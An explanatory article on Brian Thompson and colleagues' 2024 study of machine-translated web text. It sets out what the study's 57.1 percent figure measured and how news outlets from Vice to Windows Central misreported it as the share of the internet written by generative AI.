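# How the press reported and misreported Brian Thompson's study of machine translation on the web

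## What the study measured and what its 57.1 percent is a share of

Free online services have offered machine translation (translation by software) since late 1997, and website owners have long used it to publish the same text in many languages at little cost. In January 2024 five researchers, most of them at Amazon, posted a study of how this had affected the web. Its figure of 57.1 percent is a share of the sentences for which software had already found a translation, and those sentences made up about a ninth of the collection the researchers started from. News outlets misreported the figure, first as a share of the whole web and by the autumn, in some cases, as the share of the internet written by generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that compose new text on request.

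In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Brian Thompson and four colleagues studied how much web text exists in several languages and whether people or machines had translated it. Thompson, Peter Frisch and Marcello Federico worked at AWS AI Labs, in Amazon's cloud business, and Tobias Domhan worked elsewhere at Amazon. Mehak Dhaliwal, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, did the work as an Amazon intern. They posted the paper as a preprint on 11 January 2024, revised it in June, and published it in August in the Findings of ACL 2024, a companion volume to the main conference on language technology.

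### From a web archive to groups of translations

The text came from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The archive is only a sample of the web, because its software finds pages by following links and never reaches everything. For *CCMatrix*, Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2021), all at Facebook, used 32 snapshots of the archive and split the pages into sentences. They dropped exact repeats, sentences of more than 500 characters, and sentences that two language identification programs labeled differently. That left 71 billion sentences in 90 languages, 14.3 billion of them in English.

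The Facebook team then looked for translations by meaning. A program called LASER turns each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers that work like coordinates, so that sentences with similar meanings land close together whatever their language. Closeness alone is an inconsistent test, because some sentences have many near neighbours and others hardly any. The team therefore used a ratio, the margin score:

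margin = similarity of the two sentences ÷ their average similarity to their nearest neighbours

The average covers sixteen neighbours for each of the two sentences. A score of 1 means the two are no closer to each other than they are to their neighbours on average. The team kept pairs that scored at least 1.06, a cut-off it chose because translation software trained on those pairs performed well. The resulting collection, ccMatrix, contains nearly 11 billion sentence pairs.

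This procedure does not check whether anyone translated the sentences it matches. For each pair of languages it searched, the program compared every sentence in one with every sentence in the other, wherever on the web they had appeared. If two people independently wrote the same short remark, one in French and the other in German, the program could count their sentences as a translation.

A pair shows only that a sentence exists in two languages, so Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs to find out whether it exists in more. In their deliberately simple example, ccMatrix might match "hello" with the Spanish "hola" and with the Portuguese "olá". Both pairs contain "hello", so they combine into one group of three. The researchers call such a group a translation tuple, and they describe a sentence as multi-way parallel when its tuple spans three or more languages.

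Their program went through the pairs from the highest margin score to the lowest. If neither sentence in a pair had come up before, the pair became a new tuple. If only one had, the other joined its tuple, and if both had, the program skipped the pair. The 10.9 billion pairs contain 21.7 billion sentences counting repeats, or 7.9 billion unique sentences, which the program grouped into 2.2 billion tuples. Some tuples held versions of the same sentence in one language that differed only in punctuation or capitalization. The researchers kept one of each, which left 6.38 billion sentences, and named this corpus MWccMatrix.

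### The table behind the number

The paper sorts MWccMatrix by how many languages each tuple spans:

| Languages in the tuple | Sentences (billions) | Share of sentences | Tuples (millions) | Share of tuples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.736 | 42.9% | 1,368 | 62.5% |
| Three or four | 1.895 | 29.7% | 573 | 26.2% |
| Five to seven | 1.004 | 15.7% | 177 | 8.1% |
| Eight or more | 0.745 | 11.7% | 70 | 3.2% |
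| All tuples | 6.379 | 100% | 2,188 | 100% |

The 57.1 percent is the sum of the shares of sentences for three or more languages (29.7, 15.7 and 11.7 percent). That is 3.64 billion of 6.38 billion sentences, though the paper's text gives 3.63 billion.

The table starts with sentences found in two languages and has no row for those found in only one, because a sentence needed a match in another language to enter the corpus. Of the sentences with a detected translation, 57.1 percent belonged to groups spanning at least three languages.

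Even within MWccMatrix, the multi-way parallel share depends on whether one counts tuples or sentences. Only 37.5 percent of the tuples are multi-way parallel, but the share of sentences is higher because large tuples contain more of them. For example, with two tuples of two languages each and one of eight, a third of the tuples are multi-way parallel but two thirds of the sentences are.

Thompson and colleagues state the denominator next to the 57.1 percent figure, as does Amazon Science on *MWccMatrix*, the page that accompanies the study's code. But the paper introduces the corpus more loosely, as "a multi-way parallel representation of the web". Readers who take that phrase literally will mistake 57.1 percent of the corpus for 57.1 percent of the web, and the paper's title encourages the same mistake.

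### The share of everything crawled

The paper also gives percentages with the larger denominator, the unique sentences that the Facebook team started from. For each language where they could, the researchers calculated the share of that language's sentences that had at least one translation. It was 9.4 percent for English and 17.5 percent for French. Thompson and colleagues consider these shares quite high, and they may well be, since 9.4 percent of the 14.3 billion English sentences is about 1.35 billion. Still, more than nine in ten English sentences had no detected translation, by machine or by hand.

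Neither paper gives the multi-way parallel share of all the crawled sentences, which a headline about the whole web would have needed. Two divisions, which appear in neither paper, give a rough estimate.

Of the 71 billion unique sentences, 7.9 billion, or 11 percent, entered MWccMatrix. The 3.64 billion multi-way parallel sentences are 5.1 percent of the 71 billion. This slightly understates the share, because the 3.64 billion excludes near-duplicates and the 71 billion includes them. If near-duplicates were spread evenly across the tuples, the numerator would be 57.1 percent of 7.9 billion, or 4.5 billion, which is 6.4 percent of the 71 billion. The share is therefore around 5 or 6 percent.

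Out of every 100 unique sentences in the crawl, about 89 had no detected translation and 11 had at least one. Of those 11, roughly 5 existed in two languages and 6 in three or more.

The estimate has errors in both directions. The matching certainly missed translations, which lowers the estimate. Ninety languages make 4,005 possible pairs, and Schwenk and colleagues searched 1,197 of them, covering every pair only among 27 "bridge languages". Their search method also gave up some completeness for speed, and LASER misses more true matches in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training software.

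False matches make the 57.1 percent figure too high. Several of the sample tuples that Amazon Science prints are odd. One groups the English "My goal became to simply sit" with six other sentences, including a Russian one about "our task" and a Japanese one that urges a teacher to at least sit down. It counts as a seven-language tuple, though the sentences look more like separate remarks about sitting than translations of each other. Another puts "22% Health and Wellnes" together with a Polish line that means "-21% blood and beauty".

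For *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva had nine professional translators check samples of English, Sinhala and Tamil sentence pairs from ccMatrix and a similar collection. Although the samples came from the pairs that software had ranked best, the translators found mistranslations, text copied without being translated, strings of product measurements, and an Armenian sentence labeled as English.

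Common Crawl may also overrepresent translated pages. Web pages often link to their own translations, which a crawler that follows links may find more easily than other new pages. Thompson and colleagues expect that combining many snapshots will at least partly offset this bias.

The multi-way parallel share is a share of sentences. It would probably be smaller if measured by amount of text, because sentences in tuples with more languages tend to be shorter. In English, sentences from two-language tuples average 104 characters, while those from tuples of eight or more languages average 60. German, French and Chinese show the same pattern, and Japanese shows a weaker one.

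For the headlines to be right, 57 percent of all 71 billion sentences would have to be multi-way parallel, which would mean the search missed about nine in ten of the multi-way parallel sentences. The errors listed here are unlikely to explain that many misses.

### Why the 57.1 percent is not a count of machine translations

A tuple includes the original sentence if the crawl picked it up. Thompson and colleagues say in a footnote that they call every sentence in a tuple a "translation" and do not try to identify the original. The corpus has about 820 million multi-way parallel tuples. If each contained its original, 820 million of the 3.64 billion sentences in those tuples would not be translations, and the rest would make up 44 percent of the corpus, not 57. Some originals will be missing from the archive, so the actual share of translations in these tuples is higher than 44 percent of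 the corpus. The two-language tuples, which the 57.1 percent leaves out, must also contain some machine translation. The 57.1 percent is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of machine translation, even within MWccMatrix.

The researchers inferred machine translation from quality rather than labeling individual sentences as human or machine work. They used CometQE, a program that scores a translation without a correct version to compare it with, on random samples of a million sentence pairs in each of eight directions: English to and from German, Japanese and Chinese, and French to and from German. The average score was 74.5 for pairs from two-language tuples, 72.7 for three or four languages, 70.4 for five to seven, and 68.3 for eight or more, a total drop of 6.2 points. Scores dropped in all eight directions, by between 3.3 points (Japanese to English) and 8.8 points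 (Chinese to English), and for both short and long sentences.

The researchers think text in very many languages is worse because machines translated it. Another possible reason is that large tuples contain looser matches, like the one about sitting, which would also score badly. But pairs from larger tuples tend to have higher LASER margin scores, and looser matching should have lowered them. This counts against the second explanation, though not decisively. The researchers then tested LASER on professional translations and on the output of five online translation systems, and found that it rated the machine output closer to the source, by about 2.8 percent on average. We would therefore expect machine translation to produce high LASER scores together with low quality scores.

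Labelling sentences one by one would have been hard, and still is. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 whether a person or a machine had translated a given text. Without examples to learn from, the models identified between 14 and 30 percent of the machine translations into English. Classifiers trained for the task did much better on familiar material but did worse on translation systems and subjects they had not met. Results were also more reliable for passages of a few sentences than for single sentences, which are all that MWccMatrix contains. Poor machine translation was easier to spot than good, which would have helped, because much of the machine translation on the web before 2020 came from software that was poor by later standards.

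### What the study concludes about low-resource languages

The paper's strongest claim is that machine translation makes up most of the translated text, and a large fraction of all web text, in lower-resource languages. This claim does not cover the web as a whole.

The paper infers from three findings that a large fraction of the web in lower-resource languages is machine-translated. Sentences that exist in very many languages are mostly machine translations, judging by the quality scores. In lower-resource languages, most translated sentences belong to these large groups of translations. The average tuple size is 8.6 for the ten smallest languages in ccMatrix, against 4.0 for the ten largest. A large fraction of all sentences in lower-resource languages also have at least one translation.

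In the totals that Schwenk and colleagues published, English has about one matched pair for every five sentences, while Swahili, with only 9 million sentences in the collection, has about seven pairs for every sentence. The ratio varies among low-resource languages, however, and Sinhala has about two pairs for every three sentences.

The quality scores come from English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, which all have plenty of text, because CometQE is most reliable for such languages. Applying the result to Swahili is therefore an extrapolation. The share of all sentences that have a translation is also unknown for the 36 smallest of the 90 languages, because Schwenk and colleagues reported total sentence counts only for the 54 largest. The claim about total web text therefore rests on the smaller languages among those 54. Thompson and colleagues do not expect it to hold for languages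 that translation software does not support.

Thompson and his co-authors have one piece of outside support. The makers of ParaCrawl, another collection of translated web text, told them that in low-resource languages covered by popular translation software, simple rules to filter out text from common translation plug-ins removed most of the scraped sentence pairs. This evidence is second-hand, but it concerns the languages that lack quality scores.

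To find out what kind of text gets translated so widely, the researchers had professional linguists sort 10,000 English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion accounted for 22.5 percent of the sentences from two-language tuples and 40.1 percent of those from tuples of eight or more languages. When the researchers searched the web for 100 of the widely translated sentences, most led to articles that had taken little expertise or effort to write, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers wrote these articles in English to earn advertising income, then used software to translate them in bulk and earn more. They describe this investigation as limited and say its findings may not generalise. They worry that if developers train a language model on such pages scraped from the web, the model may be less fluent in small languages and make more things up.

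### The crawl dates and generative AI

The 32 snapshots date from December 2017 to February 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost three years after the last snapshot, so the data behind the 57.1 percent cannot include text from ChatGPT or its successors.

The study looked only for machine translation, in which a program turns existing text into another language. It had no test for text composed by a chatbot. Text that a chatbot wrote and nobody translated would have entered MWccMatrix only if it happened to match another sentence. Some of the confusion between the two is understandable. By 2017 the leading translation services ran on neural networks, so their output was in a sense the work of AI. The paper's abstract also describes the translated material as "machine generated", a phrase that by 2024 most readers would have connected with chatbots.

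The researchers used one text generator, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, only to measure how predictable the English sentences were. The widely translated sentences were more predictable. Thompson and colleagues knew of no public collection covering the web after February 2020 that anyone could use to repeat the analysis.

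## The first reports in January 2024: Vice, Futurism and the technology press

Much of the January coverage goes back to one story, *A 'Shocking' Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine*, which Jules Roscoe wrote for Motherboard, Vice's technology section. A course reading list dates it to 17 January 2024, six days after Thompson and colleagues posted their preprint. Walker (2024), in *Report on the News Story, "A 'Shocking' Amount of the Web"*, a model answer for a computer science course, gives 12 January. The 17th is more likely, because Roscoe wrote that the researchers had submitted the paper "last Thursday", which was 11 January. A reporter writing on the 12th would have said "yesterday".

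### The claims in the Vice story

The paper's strongest claim is about low-resource languages. Roscoe had corresponded with Mehak Dhaliwal, the former Amazon intern among the authors, who said the study began when several colleagues who worked on machine translation and spoke such languages natively noticed that much of the internet in those languages looked machine-translated. "So the insight really came from the low-resource language speakers," Dhaliwal told Vice, and the team did the study to see how widespread the problem was.

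Dhaliwal also said that most languages share their translated text with the largest languages. A sentence is more likely to have a French version than a version in a low-resource language because there is so much more French. This helps explain why small languages appear in large groups of translations. A sentence that exists in Xhosa probably also exists in French and several other large languages.

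Roscoe correctly reported that the researchers suspected bulk translation was a way to earn advertising income, and kept both uses of "likely" when quoting them. Roscoe did not mention how little evidence they had, which was 100 sentences from one topic, conversation and opinion. Roscoe also gave five to ten words as the length of widely translated sentences in general, when it was the typical length of those 100 sentences.

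The story's main error is in its second paragraph, where Roscoe wrote that over half of all web sentences had been "translated into two or more languages". Further down, Roscoe correctly gave the figure as 57.1 percent of "the sentences in the corpus", but offered it as proof that most of the internet is translated. Roscoe accurately described the corpus as 6.38 billion sentences scraped from the web, but did not explain that each was included because software had found a match for it in another language. Anyone who takes the corpus for a general sample of the web will conclude that most of the web has translations. The sentences in question make up about 5 or 6 percent of everything crawled.

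Walker, who cites the Vice story but not the paper, noticed a different problem with the number. He reasoned that each group of translations should contain one original, so the translated sentences would probably make up less than half of the collection. But he too described the collection as sentences gathered from web pages, and nothing in the Vice story could have shown him that this was wrong.

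The same omission affects the averages that Vice printed. Roscoe gave the average parallelism of languages like English or French as 4, and took this to mean that their sentences had translations in three other languages. But the average covers only sentences with at least one detected translation, and more than nine in ten English sentences in the crawl had none.

Vice's original subtitle was less accurate than the article. In it, Vice warned that "most of the text we view online" had a poor translation in one or more languages, usually by a machine. The researchers counted each distinct sentence once, however many people had read it, so their data don't show what people view. Only about 11 percent of the crawled sentences had a detected translation. A sentence that has been translated into another language also need not be a translation itself; for example, a person reading the original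 English tips for boat owners does not see the bad Xhosa version.

Roscoe also wrote that lower-resource languages "tended to have much worse translations". The researchers did not test this. Their quality scores came from five large languages, which did not include the story's two examples, Wolof and Xhosa, and compared sentences that exist in two languages with sentences that exist in many. Roscoe supported the claim with a quotation from the paper about the number of languages a sentence appears in, which a reader would easily mistake for evidence about small languages. The claim may well be true, because translation software usually does worse when it has little text to learn from, as Roscoe explained, and sentences in small languages tend to be among those that exist in many languages, which scored badly.

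### How the preprint's wording contributed

The paper made Roscoe's mistake easier to make. Its title names no particular languages, although the abstract limits the claim about total web content to lower-resource ones. Thompson and colleagues headed their first analysis "Much of the Web is Translated", but the two examples they give are 9.4 percent of English sentences and 17.5 percent of French ones, and few readers would call 9.4 percent "much".

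The 57.1 percent figure appears in the next part of the paper, under a more careful heading, "Translations on the Web are Highly Multi-way Parallel". The sentence that introduces it gives the total as the 6.38 billion sentences "in our 2.19B translation tuples". In the caption of the table beside it, however, the figure is the share "of all sentences" that come from multi-way parallel tuples. The caption opens with the name of the corpus, MWccMatrix, so "all sentences" can only mean all the sentences in that corpus. But readers need to know already that the corpus contains only sentences with a detected translation to understand it that way.

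The January version also had no limitations section and did not give the dates of the crawl. The paper's wording helps explain the error but does not fully excuse it, because the correct total was in the text and Roscoe had repeated part of it.

### Whether "AI-translated" is a fair description

Vice put "AI-Translated" in its headline, though Roscoe never used the term in the article. Some readers objected to the label. One asked on Feddit, a discussion forum, "Are we just calling everything AI now?" Another replied that the label fitted in this case because websites had used AI to translate their pages, and the translations were poor.

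The reply has some merit, since the leading translation services already ran on neural networks by the time of the crawl. But the crawl also picked up pages that website owners had translated years earlier. In a footnote, Thompson and colleagues note that machine translation accumulated on the web over many years, from whatever systems were available at the time. Some of those systems used dictionaries and hand-written rules, which few people in 2024 would have called AI.

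The larger problem is that the headline suggested chatbots had translated the web. ChatGPT was fourteen months old in January 2024, and saying that the web was "already" AI-translated implied that this had happened in roughly that time. "Machine-translated", which Roscoe used in the article's first sentence, would have covered both old and new translation software without bringing chatbots to mind.

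"Trash" is also too broad, because some machine-translated pages have nothing to do with advertising. Slashdot, a technology discussion site, posted the paper's abstract on 24 January. A commenter there who worked in public administration in Europe described adding Google Translate to all of the administration's websites, because there was a real need for translations and no money for human translators.

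### Futurism and the language models

Futurism, a technology news site, followed with *Huge Proportion of Internet Is AI-Generated Slime, Researchers Find* (2024). The article cites Vice's report of 17 January, and a nonprofit, the Lifeboat Foundation, reposted its opening on 21 January, so it must have appeared between those dates. beSpacific, a blog about legal and technology research, reposted the first two paragraphs.

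Futurism repeated Vice's wrong total, giving it as 57.1 percent "of all of the sentences on the internet". It also told readers that the poor quality and enormous scale of the translations suggested that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, had both written and translated the material. This claim appears in neither the Vice story nor the paper. In the next paragraph, Futurism stated without qualification that AI was generating bad English articles and that AI translation tools were then turning them into other languages.

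The crawl dates rule this out, because the last snapshot is almost three years older than ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2 came out in 2019, while the crawl was under way, but it cannot have written the pages collected in 2017 and 2018. Although the preprint did not give the crawl dates, Futurism could have worked out from it that none of the sentences were newer than 2021, because Thompson and colleagues name ccMatrix as their source and cite a 2021 publication for it.

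The confusion probably began with the word "generated". The researchers described low-quality content "generated in English", meaning that it was first written in English. The low quality they saw in those articles is also common in hurried human writing. Dhaliwal had told Vice, in an interview about translation, that content people see on the web "may have been generated by a machine". By early 2024 "generated" had become the ordinary word for what chatbots do. Futurism had been covering chatbot output closely, and its article on the study also mentioned Amazon product listings whose titles were error messages from OpenAI's software.

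Futurism also wrote that the translated material "gets worse each time", filling regions of the web with "copies of copies". That describes a chain, in which software translates an English text into French, then the French into Swahili, adding errors at every step. The researchers instead thought that publishers translated English articles into many languages, and they found that translations scored lower when a sentence existed in more languages. They could not have measured decay along a chain, because they did not try to establish which sentence in a group was the original or in what order the others appeared. Roscoe's description of the finding, "often with increasingly worse quality", was ambiguous and could have led Futurism to its interpretation.

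Also on 21 January, Low (2024) reposted an extract from Vice on a personal blog under a new headline, *57.1 Percent Of Sentences On Web Incorrectly Translated By AI*. The headline described every sentence with versions in three or more languages as a mistranslation. The researchers had reported average quality scores for samples of sentence pairs, and had not counted how many translations were wrong. The next day the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, included the Vice story in its news digest, where Walker found it.

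### Reports that kept closer to the paper

The abstract does not mention 57.1 percent, so outlets that relied on it could not misreport that figure. Slashdot ran only the abstract and added no errors, though one commenter soon complained about recipe pages supposedly written by ChatGPT. On 25 January, the technology news site Fudzilla loosely paraphrased the abstract in *Lost in translation* (2024). The article blamed "tight fisted companies" that wanted to save money on human translators, whereas the researchers had suspected publishers of chasing ad revenue.

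The Decoder's *"Shocking amount" of low-quality machine translations on the web could affect LLMs* was the most careful of the news reports. The Decoder, a site that covers AI, wrote that the team had "collected billions of translations" and removed the duplicates. Vice had left out the fact that the collection consisted of translations to begin with. The Decoder made its claims about "multilingual web content" and about translations, especially in low-resource languages, and it left out the 57.1 percent figure. It did overreach in places. For example, it described much of the content as low-quality English material translated for advertising, which the researchers had inferred from their 100 sentences.

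In late January, Politico's *A red flag for AI translation* (2024), an edition of its technology newsletter, improved on the phrase "AI-translated" by attributing the text to "older AIs", which it distinguished from today's chatbots. It also discussed only lesser-used languages. Brian Thompson told the newsletter he could not comment, but pointed to the paper's suggestion that developers detect machine-translated text and remove it before training. To quote an author, Politico therefore reused Dhaliwal's quotation from Vice, spelling out "MT" as machine translation.

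Politico went beyond the evidence on how machine-translated text affects chatbots. It reported as a finding that current models train disproportionately on machine-translated articles and produce worse output as a result. Thompson and colleagues had not examined any company's training data or trained a language model, and had only warned that this might happen. The newsletter did quote Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who doubted that the problem would cause model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in AI models trained repeatedly on the output of other models. But it introduced his doubts by calling the researchers' results "photocopy-of-a-photocopy", the same chain of copies that Futurism had imagined.

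Techdirt's *Research Suggests A Large Proportion Of Web Material*, by Glyn Moody, quoted whole passages of the paper, so readers could check his summary against the original. Moody also made his discussion of model collapse conditional on the result holding "beyond the dataset studied". But he misreported the paper's main count, writing that 2.19 billion of the 6.38 billion sentences, or 34 percent, were in multi-way translations. The 2.19 billion is the number of groups, including those with only two languages, and the correct count of sentences is about 3.6 billion.

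Moody's account of the study also doesn't match the long passages he quotes. He introduced the study as an examination of "today's low-cost AI translation tools", directly above a quotation in which the researchers describe the "long-term availability" of machine translation. Later he suggested that the English originals were "possibly AI-generated". His headline covers material in all languages other than English, including French and German, but the researchers made their claim about total web content only for lower-resource languages.

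In March, A. G. Elrod, who teaches English and AI ethics at HZ University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands, wrote about the study for university staff in *The Machine-Translated Web* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2024). Elrod correctly gave the size of the corpus as 6.4 billion sentences but stated that 57.1 percent of them "resulted from AI translation", a figure that also includes originals and human translations.

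In September 2023, Elrod had argued in another magazine that generative AI could produce counterfeit knowledge on a huge scale. He now wrote that the study "indicates that such an inundation has already occurred". Although he cited the paper directly and repeated its description of the corpus, he treated web pages from before 2021 as evidence of what ChatGPT and its competitors had done.

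## How "57 percent of the internet is AI-generated" became a headline in autumn 2024

The 57 percent figure returned to the news in August and September 2024, in stories about whether AI systems would get worse by training on one another's output. These stories combined the Amazon translation study with an unrelated experiment on model collapse that *Nature* published on 24 July. Most outlets had at least said in January that the study was about translation, but by September several were reporting that AI had produced more than half of the internet.

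### The Forbes article and the reports that followed

The second wave probably began with an article in Forbes. Business Insider India's *The internet has more AI-generated content today than human-created* (5 September 2024) cited Forbes for an Amazon Web Services study and said that 57 percent of internet content "is generated by AI". It added that Forbes had quoted an expert who expected the share to reach 90 percent by 2025, which makes the 57 percent look like a recent measurement of a fast-rising share. The article also opened with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and said the internet had been filling up with AI text since then, but the sentences behind the figure were all online by February 2020.

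Two other reports probably preserve more of what Forbes wrote. *AI's Silent Self-Destruction and Its Threat to the Internet*, on thetimes.gr, dates from August, since it places the *Nature* paper "last month". The technology site TechStory published Harikrishnan A's *Over 57% of Internet Content Now AI Generated, New Study Finds* on 4 September 2024. Both mention that Google searches for AI had reached 92 percent of their peak, and both describe a machine-written passage about "jack-tailed rabbits", although the animals in the *Nature* paper are black-tailed jackrabbits. Two writers are unlikely to have made that mistake independently, so they almost certainly had a common source, or one copied the other.

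According to thetimes.gr, AI had "generated or translated" about 57 percent of all text on the internet. Harikrishnan A wrote that the text was AI-generated or had "been processed through an AI algorithm". Business Insider India said only that it was AI-generated. If their common source was Forbes, as the timing suggests, Business Insider India shortened the claim.

The Greek site clearly attributed the number to a "separate study", which it said Amazon researchers had published in June. Thompson and colleagues had only revised their January preprint that month, so the June date made a seven-month-old finding look new. The abstract does not contain the figure, so whoever first wrote the sentence had either opened the paper or combined its June date with a number from the January press coverage.

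The date also makes the error harder to excuse, because the June revision had added the crawl dates missing from the January version. Anyone who read them could have seen that ChatGPT wrote none of the text.

### What the *Nature* paper tested

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that, and repeated the process for nine rounds. The text deteriorated, though much less when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round. They chose the share of machine-written text themselves, so they did not need to measure its share of the web and did not try to.

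Their paper is about what may happen "once" language models write much of the text online. They describe the models of the time as trained mostly on human writing and say it is unclear how anyone could track machine-written text at scale. The paper gives reporters no number to show how close the danger is, and the Amazon figure seemed to supply one.

Harikrishnan A made this step explicit, writing that the high proportion of AI text "means that AI systems are increasingly trained on their own outputs". That doesn't follow, even if one accepts the 57 percent figure. Most of the machine-made text in the Amazon data came from translation programs, which rework existing text, and a chatbot that learns from it is not learning from its own earlier writing.

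Both papers raise concerns about training on text scraped from the web. But Thompson and colleagues warn about poor translations getting into the training data at all. They did not study a loop in which each model is trained on the previous model's output.

Several reports also misdescribed the experiment, in which each step was a new round of training. Business Insider India wrote that quality began to drop "after just two prompts" and that the answers were nonsense by the ninth attempt, and thetimes.gr likewise described prompts and queries. If that were right, a chatbot would give nonsense answers once someone had asked it nine questions in a row. In the experiment, the nonsense came in the ninth round of training, when the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

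### Windows Central and Digital Trends

Windows Central, a site that covers Microsoft products, used the number in a story about copyright and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The headline began *Sam Altman indicated it's impossible to create ChatGPT without copyrighted material* and credited the 57 percent to "a new study". According to the site's summary, AI had generated 57 percent of content published online, which left little original material for training AI tools and led to more inaccurate answers.

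The number in that summary comes from the Amazon paper and the reasoning from the research on model collapse. Windows Central also carried comments from Ilia Shumailov, the *Nature* paper's first author, so readers could easily conclude that his team had measured the 57 percent. The summary left out the words "or translated", which appeared in the body of the article, as a reader who objected to the headline pointed out.

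Other outlets then credited Windows Central for Shumailov's comments. In Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge*, Andrew Tarantola wrote that Shumailov had told Windows Central it was surprising "how fast model collapse kicks in". But thetimes.gr had paraphrased the same remarks in August and attributed them to an email exchange, so they probably first appeared elsewhere, perhaps in Forbes.

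Tarantola had clearly looked at the translation study. He gave its full title, explained what machine translation is, and quoted the sentence in which the researchers limit their claim about total web content to lower-resource languages. That sentence contradicts his headline, which has no such limit. He also opened by saying that search results "really are getting worse", but the study did not examine the quality of search results. The researchers searched the web only to trace 100 sentences to their sources.

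His most serious mistake comes after the quotation from Shumailov, which ends with a warning that model collapse can have serious consequences. Tarantola then wrote that the researchers had "demonstrated those consequences" when they asked linguists to sort English sentences by topic. Those researchers were Thompson's team, not Shumailov's, and they trained no language model in the translation study, so they could not have demonstrated model collapse.

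Tarantola then reported that conversation and opinion rose from 22.5 to 40.1 percent "of those published", as if such writing had been taking over the web. Both percentages come from the same crawl, the first for sentences found in two languages and the second for sentences found in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues attribute the difference to what publishers choose to translate. Their wording made the error easier, because they call the difference a "dramatic shift" and describe the topic as "increasing". A reader who has just learned that model collapse reduces the variety of a model's output might well take a shift toward chatty articles as an example of it.

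Digital Trends also reported that the researchers had checked 100 widely translated sentences and traced most of them to "content farms". The researchers had drawn all 100 from the conversation and opinion topic, which probably contains more lightweight articles than law or religion. They found no sign that the English articles were translations.

### "AI-generated or translated using an AI algorithm"

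Digital Trends described the 57 percent this way in its opening paragraph. The wording is misleading because "or" suggests that the researchers looked for two kinds of text and added them together, when they had looked only for translations. It still sounds careful because it mentions translation, which is the paper's subject.

Changing "AI-generated" to "machine-translated" would not fully correct the claim, because the 57 percent is a share of the sentences with a detected translation, not of everything in the crawl.

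The claim also grew to cover more kinds of material. The researchers counted distinct sentences. Thetimes.gr and TechStory called these "text", which is close enough. Business Insider India and Digital Trends wrote "content", which also covers pictures, video and music, none of which the researchers studied.

The words about translation were easy to lose because "AI-generated" came first in the phrase, was short enough for a headline, and was widely understood by 2024. In the body of the TechStory article, Harikrishnan A wrote that "about 57%" of internet text was AI-generated or processed by an AI algorithm. The headline changed "about" to "over" and "text" to "content", dropped the part about processing, and added "now", which made the situation sound recent.

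The table lists the main changes in chronological order. An outlet did not necessarily copy the one above it, and the autumn reports may have drawn little on those from January.

| Source | What the figure described | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, January 2024 | 57.1% of sentences with a detected translation are in groups spanning three or more languages | |
| Vice, January 2024 | Over half of the sentences on the web have translations in two or more languages | The denominator became the whole web |
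| Futurism, January 2024 | 57.1% of all sentences on the internet have such translations, probably the work of large language models | Chatbots entered the story |
| thetimes.gr, August 2024 | AI generated or translated about 57% of all text on the internet | New writing by AI became part of the 57% |
| Business Insider India, 5 September 2024 | AI generated 57% of content on the internet | Translation dropped out, and text became content |
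| Digital Trends, headline, after the Windows Central story | 57% of the internet may be "AI sludge" | The whole 57% became worthless |

The change in the second row distorted the number most, making the share look about ten times as large as it was. The later changes affected what readers thought the number measured.

### The "dead internet theory"

The figure also became evidence for the "dead internet theory", the belief that bots and automatically produced material make up most online activity. NoypiGeeks, a Philippine technology site that still called the study new, introduced the theory and then cited the claim that AI had generated 57.1 percent of online content as a sign that the theory might be partly true.

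NoypiGeeks came closer than the other autumn reports to explaining the calculation. It reported that the researchers had identified translation pairs and that 3.63 billion sentences in their dataset belonged to groups spanning three or more languages, which is the correct numerator. But it left out the denominator, the 6.38 billion sentences in groups of two or more languages, and described the starting point as "a vast collection of web content". A reader would naturally assume that the 57.1 percent was a share of that collection.

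Windows Central was still repeating the claim a year later. On 3 September 2025 Sam Altman posted that he had never taken the dead internet theory very seriously, but that many Twitter accounts now seemed to be run by language models. Kevin Okemwa covered the post in Windows Central's *Sam Altman warns the "dead internet theory" may soon come true* and cited the Amazon study from "last year" as support. He said it had suggested that 57 percent of content published online was "AI-generated or translated using an AI algorithm", to the detriment of search results. The claim was now correctly attributed to Amazon and mentioned translation, but it still misstated what the 57 percent was a share of, and the newest sentences in the study's data were more than five years old.

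Okemwa made a similar substitution with another number in the same article. He cited a report by Imperva, a cybersecurity firm, for the claim that the "AI-generated" share of internet traffic rose from roughly 42 percent in 2021 to 49.6 percent in 2023. The report was about bots, programs that visit websites automatically. Many bots, including the software that collects pages for Common Crawl, have nothing to do with generative AI. Traffic also doesn't measure content, because a bot can visit a page thousands of times without adding anything to it.

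Okemwa repeated the sentence about the 57 percent word for word in Windows Central's *Sam Altman was right, the 'Dead Internet Theory' could kill the web*, also from 2025. The article reported an experiment in which researchers trained language models on datasets with different proportions of short viral posts and clickbait, and found that this junk made the models less accurate. Like the *Nature* team, the researchers had chosen those proportions for an experiment, and Okemwa again used the Amazon figure to suggest how much of the real web consisted of such material.

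## Corrections by the authors and by readers, and later counts of AI-written pages

None of the five authors appears to have publicly corrected the coverage of their study. Thompson told Politico in January 2024 that he could not comment. He later listed Vice and Futurism among the outlets that had covered the work, without mentioning that both had treated 57.1 percent as a share of the whole web.

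Dhaliwal gave another interview that spring, to Matteo Wong of The Atlantic for *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* (2024). Wong cited the study only for low-resource languages and did not use the 57.1 percent figure, so Dhaliwal had no misreported number to correct. Dhaliwal warned that developers were "already training the model on incorrect data" and that the model then tends to produce even more of it. Wong added that later models might learn from that output. This is close to model collapse, and a reader of the interview could reasonably have linked the two that autumn. But Wong and Dhaliwal described a risk to speakers of small languages, and neither put a number on it.

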